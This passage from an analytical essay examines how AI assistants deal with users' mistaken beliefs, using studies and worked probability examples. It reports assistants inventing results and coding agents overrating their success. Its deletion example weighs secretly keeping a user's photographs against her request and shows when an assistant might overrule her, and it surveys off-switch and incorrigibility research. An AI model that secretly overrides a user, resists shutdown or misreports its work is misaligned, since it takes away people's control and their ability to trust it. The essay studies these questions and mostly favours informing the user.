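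Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a press release about the study, reports that models released from May 2024 onwards, starting with GPT-4o, were 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. For older models, the figure was 38.6 per cent. But when the belief was someone else's ("Mary believes that…"), the newer models' accuracy fell by only 1.6 per cent if the belief was false. These models could evidently represent a false belief, so their failure to acknowledge the user's must have had another cause.

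In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave ten open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is always yes. When X was false, the models answered correctly 48.3 per cent of the time, averaged over "believe" and three similar expressions. Telling them not to check the facts raised this to 80.7 per cent, and telling them to check the facts lowered it to 37.2 per cent. The models seem to have been answering whether X was true instead of whether the user believed it.

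The wording also made a large difference. Accuracy was 50 points lower for false claims than for true ones with "I vaguely remember", but 14 points higher with "I seriously doubt".

The models may have been helpful. People rarely ask an assistant what they themselves believe, and someone who did might want to know whether the belief was true. Ignoring the literal question is then an attempt to infer the user's goal, though a bad one if the user is dictating notes or describing a delusion to a therapist's assistant. Nguyen and Salim didn't test closed models such as GPT or Claude, so their results may not apply to the assistants most people use.

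These findings seem to be the opposite of the medical ones, where models went along with false assumptions. The position of the false claim in the sentence may explain the difference. "I believe that X" states the claim openly, as something to check, while "How can I get the splinter out?" takes it for granted, so the easiest thing for the model to do is answer. *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* (Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky, 2026) also uses pragmatics, the study of how people convey meaning in context, to explain why models don't challenge harmful beliefs.

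### From stating a belief to acting on it

Models have become much better at saying what someone believes. The LessWrong post *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports scores on a test where a model must correctly answer every version of a question about the same situation. GPT-4 scored 12.3 in 2023. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, compared with 87.5 for people. *UserHarness* has a model reconstruct a character's view before answering, which raised GPT-5.4's average on five sets of questions from 73 to 96 per cent. But these questions are about characters in stories, and answering them doesn't require a model to help anyone.

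*From Belief Inference to Task Action* tests separately whether a model can infer people's beliefs and whether it can act on them. In its scheduling problems, five people have to arrange five meetings. Two of them discover that an appointment can't be moved, and only some of the others hear about it. The model is asked to state what each person believes about everyone's calendar and, in a separate request, to find the best schedule given one person's beliefs. Claude Opus 5.5 stated all 455 sets of beliefs correctly, but only 67.9 per cent of its schedules were the best available. Gemini 3.1 Pro found the best schedule every time.

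Much of Opus 5.5's shortfall is probably ordinary difficulty with scheduling. On a smaller set of problems, it found the best schedule 69 per cent of the time when it had to work out the person's beliefs, and only 84 per cent even when it received them in symbolic form. The scores also depend less on beliefs than they seem to, because in 96 per cent of cases a schedule that was best given the true facts was also best given the person's beliefs. In the 19 cases where it was not, Opus 5.5 found the best schedule 10 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro all 19 times.

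The household tasks in the same benchmark show a clearer gap, though in a much smaller model. When given the correct beliefs, Qwen3.5-9B correctly predicted where a person would look for an object in 216 of 218 cases. When it had to direct two people around a house using the same kind of information, it completed one task out of 40. In 35 of the 40 attempts, it never gave anyone a job.

### Why training may favour the user's premise

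Sambara and colleagues suspect that training explains why models answer questions whose premises they have just rejected. Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their replies. If the person who asked the question also rates the reply, the rater holds the false belief. The woman with the stubbed toe wants to know how to remove a splinter, so she would find clear steps helpful and a refusal obstructive. Training on her rating would reward a reply that doesn't correct her mistake.

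Sathyanathan and colleagues offer a related explanation, that models treat agreement as what the user wants, a tendency called sycophancy. They add that reasoning models learn to settle on a single confident answer, which may make the problem worse when there is little evidence. Both explanations are plausible, but neither study varied the training to test them.

*BASIS* shows that training can push a model the other way. A small model, Qwen3-8B, was rewarded for identifying the user's belief and for solving the underlying problem. With ten turns of history, its solution scores rose by 8 to 11 points in each subject. In one case, a developer can't connect to a database from the command line and asks for a change to how the program reads its security certificate paths. The original model made the change, while the trained model worked out that the certificate settings weren't reaching the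 database program at all. This case was chosen for its clear contrast, so it doesn't show what usually happens.

The training cases appear to share the benchmark's limitation, since the researchers created them to teach models to spot users' mistaken beliefs. If every user in the training cases is mistaken, a model has no examples from which to learn when a user is right.

### False alarms

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, tested Gemini 3 Flash and several small open-weight models on questions with false presuppositions and on ordinary questions with true ones. Methods that caught more of the false presuppositions generally also rejected more of the true ones. Fact-checking was the weak point, because models tended to reject whatever they couldn't confirm.

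How much this matters depends on how often users are wrong. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and found a false presupposition in about 13 per cent. In their fact-checking tests on one set of artificial questions, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 93.7 per cent of false presuppositions but also 23.7 per cent of true ones. If it checked 1,000 presuppositions at those rates, 130 of them false, it would correctly reject about 122 and wrongly reject about 206, so nearly two thirds of its corrections would be mistaken. On questions about cancer, it rejected 69 per cent of true presuppositions, so if 13 per cent of presuppositions were again false, more than four fifths of its corrections would be mistaken.

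Patients may be wrong more often than WildChat users, which would improve those proportions. Wang and colleagues found that answering the question without looking for false presuppositions gave the best overall score at the 13 per cent rate. But their scoring penalises an unnecessary correction as much as a missed error of the same degree, and an unnecessary correction may harm a cancer patient much less than acting on a myth would.

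This is the closest any of these tests comes to measuring whether a model wrongly assumes that a person is mistaken. The ordinary questions check whether a model accepts a true fact, but not whether it accepts an unusual goal, such as Ruth's wish to visit a bakery that she knows has closed. None of these tests deliberately includes requests that look mistaken but aren't.

A test of this kind could use pairs of users who see the same error message and make the same request. One programmer wants her program to run and mistakenly thinks the package is missing. Her colleague knows it is installed and wants to see whether the installation script works. Earlier messages would contain enough evidence to tell the two apart. The programmer needs to switch environments and her colleague needs the package reinstalled, so a model that always applied the same fix would fail one of them.

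## Users' false beliefs about what the AI system can do

Nadia has 2,000 customer comments in a spreadsheet and wants a report on what people complain about most. She asks an AI assistant for a formula that counts how many comments contain the word "late". The assistant could read every comment and write the report itself, but she assumes it can't because the last one she tried, two years ago, couldn't.

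Nadia is wrong about her helper, not about the outside world like the programmer who thought her package was missing. People choose what to ask for partly based on what they think the helper can do. Someone who underrates an assistant may ask for a small step and plan to do the rest herself, while someone who overrates it may hand over a task it can't do or leave out information she thinks it already has.

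### What the request suggests about the goal

Suppose a good report is worth 10 to Nadia and the formula is worth 3, because she would still have most of the work to do. Asking for a report subtracts 2 for the effort of explaining what she wants and checking the result. If she thinks the assistant has a 90 per cent chance of writing a good report, asking for one is worth 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7. If she thinks the chance is 10 per cent, asking is worth −1. With softmax choice and β = 1, she asks for the formula about 2 per cent of the time in the first case and 98 per cent in the second.

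The assistant initially estimates that 80 per cent of people with a spreadsheet like this want a report. The rest want only a formula and always ask for one. If the assistant assumes that users know what it can do, Nadia's request lowers the probability that she wants a report to 7 per cent. If it assumes instead that half of all users underrate it as badly as she does, the probability is 67 per cent.

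Omar makes the opposite mistake. He asks the assistant on a library computer to tailor his cover letter to a job advert and gives it the advert's web address, but this assistant can't open web pages. Suppose nine in ten people who make this request want a letter that fits the advert, and the others would accept a general letter for that kind of job. Half of those others send only the address. Among people who want a tailored letter, 95 per cent send only the address if they think the assistant can open it, and 2 per cent do so by oversight if they know it can't. If the assistant assumes Omar knows its limits, it will calculate a 74 per cent probability that he would accept a general letter. If it allows for 70 per cent of users thinking it can open the page, it will calculate a 92 per cent probability that he wants a tailored one.

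Real users make requests like Omar's. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, searched 11,429 conversations about Python programming in WildChat, whose assistant couldn't browse the web, run code or remember earlier sessions. In 450 of them, about 4 per cent, the user's prompt presupposed an ability that the assistant lacked. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that some of these users may just have been testing it. The assistant explicitly refused in only a minority of the 450. Sometimes it made up a result, which could leave the user more convinced that it had the ability. The conversations date from 2023 and 2024. Many assistants have since gained these abilities, but others that look much the same have not.

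Underrating is harder to find in a log, because Nadia's request looks like any other request for a formula. Underrating can also distort what people say about proposed help. In *Behavior Latticing* (2026), which tests a system that infers users' motivations and proposes actions, one participant said she would find the actions helpful but doubted that the agent could carry them out. A low rating for a proposal could therefore mean that the user doesn't want it or that she doesn't expect it to work. The same trade-off between desire and belief made Ann and Ben indistinguishable.

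### How people decide what an assistant can do

Most users see an assistant attempt only a few tasks and have to guess about the rest. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people judge those few tasks by how hard they would be for a human. If an AI system fails at something easy for people, or succeeds at something hard, they treat the result as strong evidence about its overall performance. This can lead them to overestimate or underestimate the system. For example, a system that fails an easy task may still be good at many others. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly reports that people expect an AI agent's abilities to be highly correlated, even after they see evidence that they aren't.

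Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from one answer to another. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change people's expectations about the other. A program trained on the judgements predicted that people would change their minds more often after a wrong answer (46 per cent) than after a right one (32 per cent).

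Some of the generalisations were wrong. Seeing Llama-2 70B solve a problem about consumer spending made people more confident that it could answer a basic arithmetic question, but it got the arithmetic wrong. Models no longer struggle with sums like that, but people can make the same mistake about other tasks that models fail. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. If a user correctly gives the first model only arithmetic, all its answers are right. If she concludes that the second can do all mathematics and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers are wrong.

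They also compared eight models by how well people's expectations would match the models' answers. GPT-4 scored best for users who would rely on a model once they were 50 per cent confident in it, but worst for users who required 99 per cent. The scores at 99 per cent ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, so the second result is weak evidence that stronger models are riskier.

People also judge an answer by how it sounds. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked participants to estimate from a model's explanation whether its answer was right. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one 75 to 78 per cent of the time. Participants' confidence was higher for the right one only 59 or 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Longer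 explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Participants did better when the model's wording, such as "I am not sure", matched its internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues found this by selecting the matching cases afterwards, and did not give people a system that matched its wording to its confidence. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all long since replaced.

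### Beliefs that lag behind the system

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, 2026) reports an experiment on how users' beliefs about an AI's abilities change with experience. 240 people used AI help with grammar, travel planning and questions about images. Each task had ten rounds. In each round, they saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it, learned whether it was right, and estimated how likely the AI was to be right in future. Their estimates partly carried over between tasks, so someone who finished one task 10 points more confident started the next 3 to 4 points more confident. On average, they changed their estimates about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule. Whether they used the AI's answer depended mainly on these estimates.

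The estimates changed less evenly than the average suggests. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed the data and found that 67 per cent of the estimates didn't change after feedback, while the rest moved nearly as far as they should under Bayes' rule. The unchanged estimates don't prove that people ignored most of the feedback, because someone whose confidence rises slightly may still report the same round number.

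Even a perfect Bayesian can be slow to notice an upgrade. The experiment's benchmark for a user's confidence is

(S × p + c) / (S + c + f)

where p is the user's initial confidence, S is how many past trials that confidence counts for, and c and f are the numbers of successes and failures since. Suppose Nadia starts at 10 per cent, S is 10, and the new assistant gets five tasks right in a row. Her confidence should rise to (1 + 5)/15 = 40 per cent, or to about 25 per cent if she adjusts half as much. Asking for the report is the better choice only above 50 per cent, which would take nine successes in a row. The formula treats the assistant's accuracy as fixed, so it gives her old experiences as much weight as new ones. And if she asks only for formulas, she may never see it write a report.

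Usage data are consistent with people learning slowly what an assistant can do. Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier brought it harder tasks. Their conversations were also about 4 percentage points more likely to succeed, after controlling for the task, model, country and other factors. But Claude itself judged whether conversations succeeded, and people who got poor results may have stopped using it. OpenAI reports that a typical "power user" of ChatGPT uses seven times as much computing power as a typical user, and sees this as a sign that most people use only a fraction of what the models can do. The analyst Benedict Evans, quoted by Willison (2026), thinks OpenAI is avoiding the simpler explanation that its product doesn't clearly meet a need. Usage figures can't show which explanation is right, because someone who knows what an assistant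 can do may still have little use for it.

Users can overrate new systems too. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), people expected AI help to save 68.5 seconds per task, but it saved about 26 seconds on difficult tasks and made no detectable difference on easy ones.

### Expectation alignment

*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes how a system can allow for a user's mistaken beliefs about it. The paper assumes that the user wants the system to reach certain states and avoid others, and that she gives it a reward function she believes will make it do so. The reward function is misspecified if, given what the system's actions really do, the best plan for maximizing that function could violate her expectations.

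In Mechergui and Sreedharan's example, a robot can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. A supervisor who confuses the two switches rewards the press that leads to the unsafe state. Any reward that would make the robot press the right switch would look wrong to her. They conclude that there may be no single "true" reward function for a system to recover, so it should look for the outcome she expected. The example works only because the reward is for pressing a switch. If she could reward being in the safe state, the same reward would work whichever switch led there.

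The algorithm assumes that the system knows the user's model of it and that the user expects it to choose a plan that maximizes her reward.

1. Using her model, the system finds every state that no best plan would visit. Any state she wants it to avoid must be on this list, or she would have chosen a different reward.
2. It finds every state that all the best plans would visit. Any state she wants it to reach must be on this second list.
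3. Using the correct model of its own actions, it looks for a plan that reaches everything on the second list and avoids everything on the first.
4. If there is no such plan, it asks her about the states that cause the conflict ("Do I need to avoid this?" or "Do I need to visit this?"). It then treats her answer as a firm rule or drops the state from the list, and tries again.

Step 3 is a linear program. Let x(s) be how often the plan visits state s, with later visits discounted, and let d(s) ≥ 0 be the amount by which it breaks the requirement for that state. The system minimises Σ d(s) subject to

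x(s) = d(s) for states it may have to avoid

x(s) + d(s) ≥ ε for states it may have to reach

Here ε is a small positive number. The paper uses 0 instead, but then every plan would satisfy the condition, including one that never reaches the goal.

Suppose a user wants a robot to take a parcel to an office and expects it to use the corridor, because she doesn't know about a moving walkway. The corridor goes on the list of states to reach, and the walkway goes on the list of states to avoid. If the corridor is blocked, the robot asks her about both, learns that she doesn't mind which route it takes, and uses the walkway.

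Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid, with simulated users who always answered correctly. They compared it with a simplified version of inverse reward design, which treats the stated reward as evidence of the true one and can't query the user. The table gives averages for the largest grid of each kind.

| Grid | Questions asked | Time in seconds | Expectations violated by the comparison method |
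|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway, 11 × 11 | 14.3 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles, 11 × 11 | 11.8 | 135 | 6.0 |
| Four rooms, 12 × 12 | 4.4 | 225 | 1.0 |
| Puddle, 11 × 11 | 2.4 | 133 | 1.3 |
| Maze, 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35 | 1.4 |

The comparison method took less than a second. A third method, which does ask questions, solved none of the problems within 30 minutes. Mechergui and Sreedharan guarantee that any plan their algorithm chooses won't violate any expectations, but the guarantee depends on the system having the right model of the user. A language-model assistant would have to infer that model, and it can't list every state a conversation might lead to.

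The method also works better for Omar than for Nadia. He expects a letter based on the advert, so an assistant using this method would find that it couldn't produce one and would ask about it. Nadia expects only a formula, which the assistant can provide, so it would find no conflict and ask her nothing.

### When the assistant is wrong about itself

An assistant that suspects Nadia underrates it might tell her that it can write the whole report. If the assistant overrates itself, it replaces her mistake with its own. Suppose it estimates its chance of success at 73 per cent when the true chance is 35 per cent. It would then persuade her to give up a formula worth 3 for a report with an expected value of 0.35 × 10 − 2 = 1.5. Her own estimate of 10 per cent was also wrong, but it led her to request the formula, which was the better choice.

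Those two percentages come from a test of coding agents. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult software tasks, then asked the same models to review the finished work and estimate the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
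| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Asking the models to look for bugs first made them less overconfident. But GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates for good and bad work about equally, so it got no better at telling them apart. A second opinion from another model wouldn't have helped much either. For 87 per cent of tasks, all three models agreed before starting on whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were right.

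Some models choose tasks better after experiencing failure. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose the contracts so that a model could complete about half of them. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to turn down more contracts and made more money, while others barely changed. Every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, so the main problem was the estimates. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling which tasks they could do, although Claude models did show improvement.

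Models can also misjudge their own limits. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) asked models to write a question they would probably get wrong and to supply the correct answer. Nearly all of them wrote factual questions they could clearly answer.

A model may estimate its overall error rate accurately but still be unable to identify which of its answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example in which a model has to withhold more than half of its correct answers to reduce its error rate from 25 to 5 per cent. Users of an assistant that withheld so many correct answers would come to underestimate what it can do.

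An AI system that wrongly describes what it can do can mislead people who had no view beforehand. In *Not Seeing the Whole Picture* (2026), people with visual impairments built their own assistive devices from a toolkit, with advice from an AI assistant. The assistant told one participant that they could train the camera to recognise bus stop signs, which the toolkit didn't support. Several participants were left confused about why their designs didn't work.

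An assistant's ability to open web pages or use a camera depends on how it has been set up, so the interface can display it. O'Brien and colleagues recommend telling users about such abilities outside the conversation. How well the assistant will do a task is harder to establish, and asking it is a poor way to find out. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models, including versions of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations. When the models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions had almost no correlation with what they did (0.04). Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves predicted their behaviour just as well (0.28).

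One of the nine evaluations measured how well models answered questions in different subjects. Although models could see the exact questions, their predictions of their own scores correlated less with the results (0.43) than the average scores of other models did (0.83). Nadia would therefore probably learn more from how well similar assistants have summarised customer comments than from asking this one whether it can.

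## When to correct, ask, comply or act, and the risk of paternalism

Helen asks the assistant on her laptop to permanently delete a folder of photographs. The assistant can see that her online backup stopped working last spring, so this seems to be the only copy. She may think the photographs are safe online and want to free up space, or she may know they aren't and want them gone because they come from a marriage that ended badly.

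Suppose that out of every 100 people with such a folder, ten make this request, eight because they wrongly think they have a backup and two because they want the photographs gone. Given only the request, there is then an 80 per cent chance that Helen is mistaken.

### Five ways to respond

The assistant can comply with or without mentioning that the backup is missing, ask a question, tell her the backup is missing and wait, or do what it thinks she means. In the last case, it would save a copy online before deleting the folder. This would make her belief true, much as Alice could move the medical kit to where Bob expected it.

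The best response depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose that losing the photographs by mistake has a harm of 100, keeping photographs she wanted gone has a harm of 40, and a delay has a harm of 1. Suppose also that after learning that the backup has failed, 5 per cent of mistaken people repeat the request, perhaps because they didn't read the message properly, as do 95 per cent of sincere people. The rest give up. If the assistant asks only "Are you sure?", 90 per cent of mistaken people say yes, because they learn nothing new from the question.

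| Response | Cost if she is mistaken | Cost if she is sincere | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the folder for good | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Delete it for good, then mention the backup | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Delete it, mention the backup and keep it recoverable for 30 days | 6 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Ask "Are you sure?" and act on the answer | 91 | 3 | 73.4 |
| Tell her about the backup and wait | 6 | 3 | 5.4 |
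| Save a copy online without telling her | 0 | 40 | 8 |

Mentioning the backup after a permanent deletion is useless. If Helen can still recover the folder, mentioning it afterward is the least burdensome response in the table, because a sincere user doesn't have to wait or ask twice. Asking "Are you sure?" is hardly better than saying nothing. "Do you have these saved anywhere else?" would be more useful, since a mistaken user would probably answer that the files are online. This question may take an extra exchange, but it doesn't assume the assistant is right about the backup.

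The last response harms only sincere users, mostly because it is secret. If the assistant saves a copy and tells the user, a sincere user only has to ask again to have the copy deleted. A few mistaken users would also ask for this, but the expected loss still falls from 8 to 4.6.

For a permanent deletion, telling Helen and waiting is better than complying if the chance of a mistake is above about 3 per cent. The threshold is higher when less is at stake, rising to 25 per cent if a mistake and giving up a real wish would each mean a loss of only 5. About 13 per cent of the WildChat questions that Wang and colleagues labelled contained a false presupposition. If requests were mistaken that often, an assistant should check before deleting anything permanently but let most small oddities pass.

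Worryingly, the comparison also shows that saving a secret copy scores better than telling Helen and waiting when the chance of error is above 86 per cent. The figures don't account for what she would think of the assistant if she found the photographs online a year later, or for whose decision it was.

### When the user repeats the request

Suppose the assistant tells Helen that the backup has failed and that it can find no other copy, and she again asks it to delete the folder. What the assistant should conclude depends on how often it expects mistaken people to repeat a request after such a warning.

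| What the assistant assumes | Mistaken people who ask again, per 100 | Sincere people who ask again, per 100 | Chance that Helen is mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of mistaken people ask again | 0.4 | 1.9 | 17% |
| 90% of mistaken people ask again | 7.2 | 1.9 | 79% |
| Nobody would want such photographs gone | 0.4 | 0 | 100% |

Helen says the same thing in every row. Under the first assumption, the expected loss is 17 if the assistant deletes the folder and 33 if it secretly keeps a copy, so it should do as she asks. Under the second, the losses are 79 and 8, so it should overrule her. If it treated each repetition as separate evidence, she would have to repeat the request 26 times before it thought she probably meant it.

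An assistant could easily make the wrong assumption. The 90 per cent figure is reasonable for people who click through "Are you sure?" boxes, but an assistant that learned it there and applied it to people who had just heard an important fact would ignore most of what they said next.

The third assumption is worse, because no evidence can change a probability of zero. If Helen explained that she knew there was no backup and couldn't bear to see the pictures again, the assistant would have to treat that as further confusion. Even a tiny starting probability avoids this. Suppose only one person in 10,000 wanted the photographs gone, and Helen said something that a sincere person is 1,000 times as likely to say as a mistaken one. The chance that she meant her original request would then be 56 per cent.

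The assistant may also be wrong about the backup. Suppose another three people in every 100 ask it to delete the folder because they have a copy on a drive the assistant can't see, and 95 per cent of them ask again. The chance that Helen is mistaken is then 62 per cent after her first request and 8 per cent after her second, when the chance that the assistant is mistaken is 55 per cent. This is a good reason to say "I can't find another copy" instead of "this is the only copy".

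### Models of when a machine should defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a more general form of this choice, in which a robot decides whether to let a person overrule it. The robot tries to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

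"The Off-Switch Game" proves that if a person always makes the choice that is best for her, a robot does at least as well by letting her decide whether it should act as it does by acting immediately or switching itself off. Letting her decide is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad for her, because her decision tells it which. But if the robot is certain what she wants, letting her decide is best only if she never makes a mistake.

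Suppose the robot thinks an action has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 to her and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 4. Waiting for her to decide is worth 8 if she always decides correctly. If she decides correctly with probability q, waiting is worth 12q − 4, so the robot should wait only if q is above two thirds. If the robot is certain that the action is worth 10, waiting is worth only 10q, so any doubt about her judgement gives it a reason to act without her.

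Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that should not let the toddler it is taking to preschool switch it off. Their analysis of human error covers people who occasionally choose wrongly, mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends this analysis to any pattern of beliefs and errors, and shows that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

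The model treats the person's reliability, q, as fixed. But Helen is a poor judge of whether to delete the folder only while she thinks there is a backup, so telling her there isn't one raises q. An assistant that doubts her judgement therefore has a reason to inform her before it considers overruling her, though the car can't improve the toddler's judgement this way.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives a series of orders from a person who knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot learns her preferences from these orders. They prove that the best possible robot does at least as well for her as one that always obeys, and strictly better if she ever makes a mistake. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants.

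These results depend on the robot having an accurate model of the person. In simulations, Milli and colleagues removed from the robot's model some of the features the person cared about. The robot then disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse for her than a robot that always obeyed. When they added irrelevant features instead, the robot obeyed more often and still learned to do as well as possible. They recommend erring towards a more complicated model of the person.

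One of their examples shows how a missing feature can make an order impossible to follow. Three options score −1, 0 and 1 on each of the two features in the robot's model. However much the person likes or dislikes those features, the middle option is never the best, so a robot that acts on its estimate of her preferences will never carry out an order to choose it. She may have a good reason for the order that involves a third feature. Similarly, an assistant that assumed people with photographs care only about storage space and safekeeping could not represent Helen's wish to be rid of them.

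Milli and colleagues had the robot obey its first ten orders while checking whether its model could explain them. If it couldn't, the robot kept obeying. This helped robots whose models lacked relevant features and did no harm to the others. They also showed that a robot using a simple maximum-likelihood estimate of a person's preferences acts the same way even if it is wrong about how error-prone the person is, whereas the theoretically best robot may not. This result may not help the assistant that expected 90 per cent of mistaken people to repeat themselves, because the proof assumes that people's errors are random, and a false belief can lead someone to make the same error every time.

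Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, replies that a machine may have no reason to defer in exactly the cases where deference matters most. In his example, a robot has a 10 per cent chance of containing a programming error that reverses a sign in its reward function. The risky action is really worth 2 or −50 to the person with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. The faulty robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both values are higher than 1, so no order can change its choice.

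The faulty robot causes the loss of 50 in 5 per cent of cases, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. The person can never gain more than 2, so she is worse off on average with the robot. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the robot can weigh the command against its own estimate. If the programmers instead make shutdown automatic, she can order the safe action and then shut down any robot that disobeys, and the expected value rises to 0.9. Carey adds that this fails if the robot can avoid situations where the command works.

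He also finds a gap in Milli and colleagues' safeguard. A robot might record two actions under one name when the person considers them very different. It would then predict her orders perfectly and still do the wrong thing. For example, an assistant that recorded both "delete" and "archive" as "tidy up" would pass the test, but Helen would still have her photographs.

The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes this as a debate over whether a robot's readiness to disobey is a feature or a bug. Both sides have a point because they make different assumptions. Milli and colleagues show what a machine could gain by disobeying if its model were right, while Carey shows that it can't be relied on to detect when its model is wrong.

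Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, prove that a machine does a person no harm on average if it meets three conditions, none of which requires it to know what she wants. It must shut down when she asks. It must ensure that she is "vigilant", meaning that she asks for shutdown whenever letting it continue would do more harm than stopping it, given what she knows. And it must be possible to shut it down without making her worse off than a neutral baseline. The drawback is that she has to keep supervising it.

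These arguments support obeying "stop" more strongly than obeying "delete". Stopping usually leaves things as they were, so a machine can obey at once even if it thinks the person is mistaken. Deleting Helen's only copy can't be undone, so the assistant should tell her about the backup first.

### Mill's bridge and soft paternalism

A helper who overrules someone for her own good needs more justification than a calculation that she will benefit. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill considers a man about to cross a bridge that someone has found unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, Mill thinks anyone may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, since liberty is doing what one desires and the man "does not desire to fall into the river".

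Mill's argument for stopping the man depends on the danger being certain. If the bridge is merely risky, Mill says people should warn him but not stop him, because only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Mill makes exceptions for children, people who are delirious and anyone too excited or absorbed to think properly.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this idea in *Harm to Self* (1986), a book on the limits of the criminal law. Under what he calls soft paternalism, the state may stop people from harming themselves only when their choice is substantially involuntary, or while it finds out whether the choice is voluntary. Not knowing a relevant fact can make a choice less voluntary. Hard paternalism would also let the state override people who know exactly what they are doing. Feinberg accepts that a riskier or less reversible choice should meet a higher standard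 before others treat it as voluntary.

If Helen wrongly thinks she has a backup, she doesn't want to lose her photographs any more than the man wants to fall into the river. The assistant can hold off deleting them while it tells her there is no backup. Once she knows and still wants them gone, it can no longer justify waiting on that ground. The 17 per cent calculation gives the same answer, but it is based on how likely she is to be mistaken, while soft paternalism is based on whose choice it is.

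An assistant that openly declines to help Helen delete the folder interferes much less than someone who seizes her, because she can still delete it herself. Secretly saving a copy is closer to seizing her, because she can't object to something she doesn't know about.

It is less clear when the justification ends if the facts are in dispute. Suppose one engineer says the bridge is unsafe and another says it is fine. The man hears both, believes the second and sets off. If the first engineer is right, the man is still acting on a false belief, so a strict reading of soft paternalism might allow a bystander to keep restraining him. But then a helper could restrain anyone who disagreed with a warning, on the grounds that they hadn't understood it. That would have the same effect as assuming that 90 per cent of mistaken people repeat themselves.

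A better rule is that people are informed once they understand the claim, know the evidence for it and have had a chance to reply, even if they reject the claim. The patient who refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds would count as informed if she understood what would probably happen without it, whether or not she agreed with her doctor about God.

Helpers can also present their values as facts. If the assistant tells Helen "You have no backup," she could check that. "You'll regret this" is partly a prediction, and the assistant can tell her how often people regret such deletions, if it knows. But it is up to her to weigh possible regret against her relief at being rid of the pictures.

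Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, describe someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant would distort this person's view of the facts by convincing them that the forest was degraded scrubland. It would distort their judgement of what matters by pressing them to accept that economic needs outweigh the environment. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI that replaces a user's values with its own risks disempowering the user, however good its intentions. An assistant can correct a false belief about the forest, but someone who simply cares less about forests has made no error.

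The bystander may be wrong to think the bridge is unsafe. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even a robot that knew exactly what a person valued might lack a fact she has, and so choose something she knows would be disastrous. Warning her, unlike overruling her, gives her a chance to supply that fact.

People can also agree to interference in advance. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes guidance that users have consented to from goals that others define or enforce for them. The diner who gives in to doughnuts could ask her assistant to refuse to place any order with the doughnut shop. By refusing, it would be carrying out her earlier decision. She should also decide beforehand how she can cancel the arrangement, since she may ask to cancel it while standing at the counter.

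### Grave harm and little time

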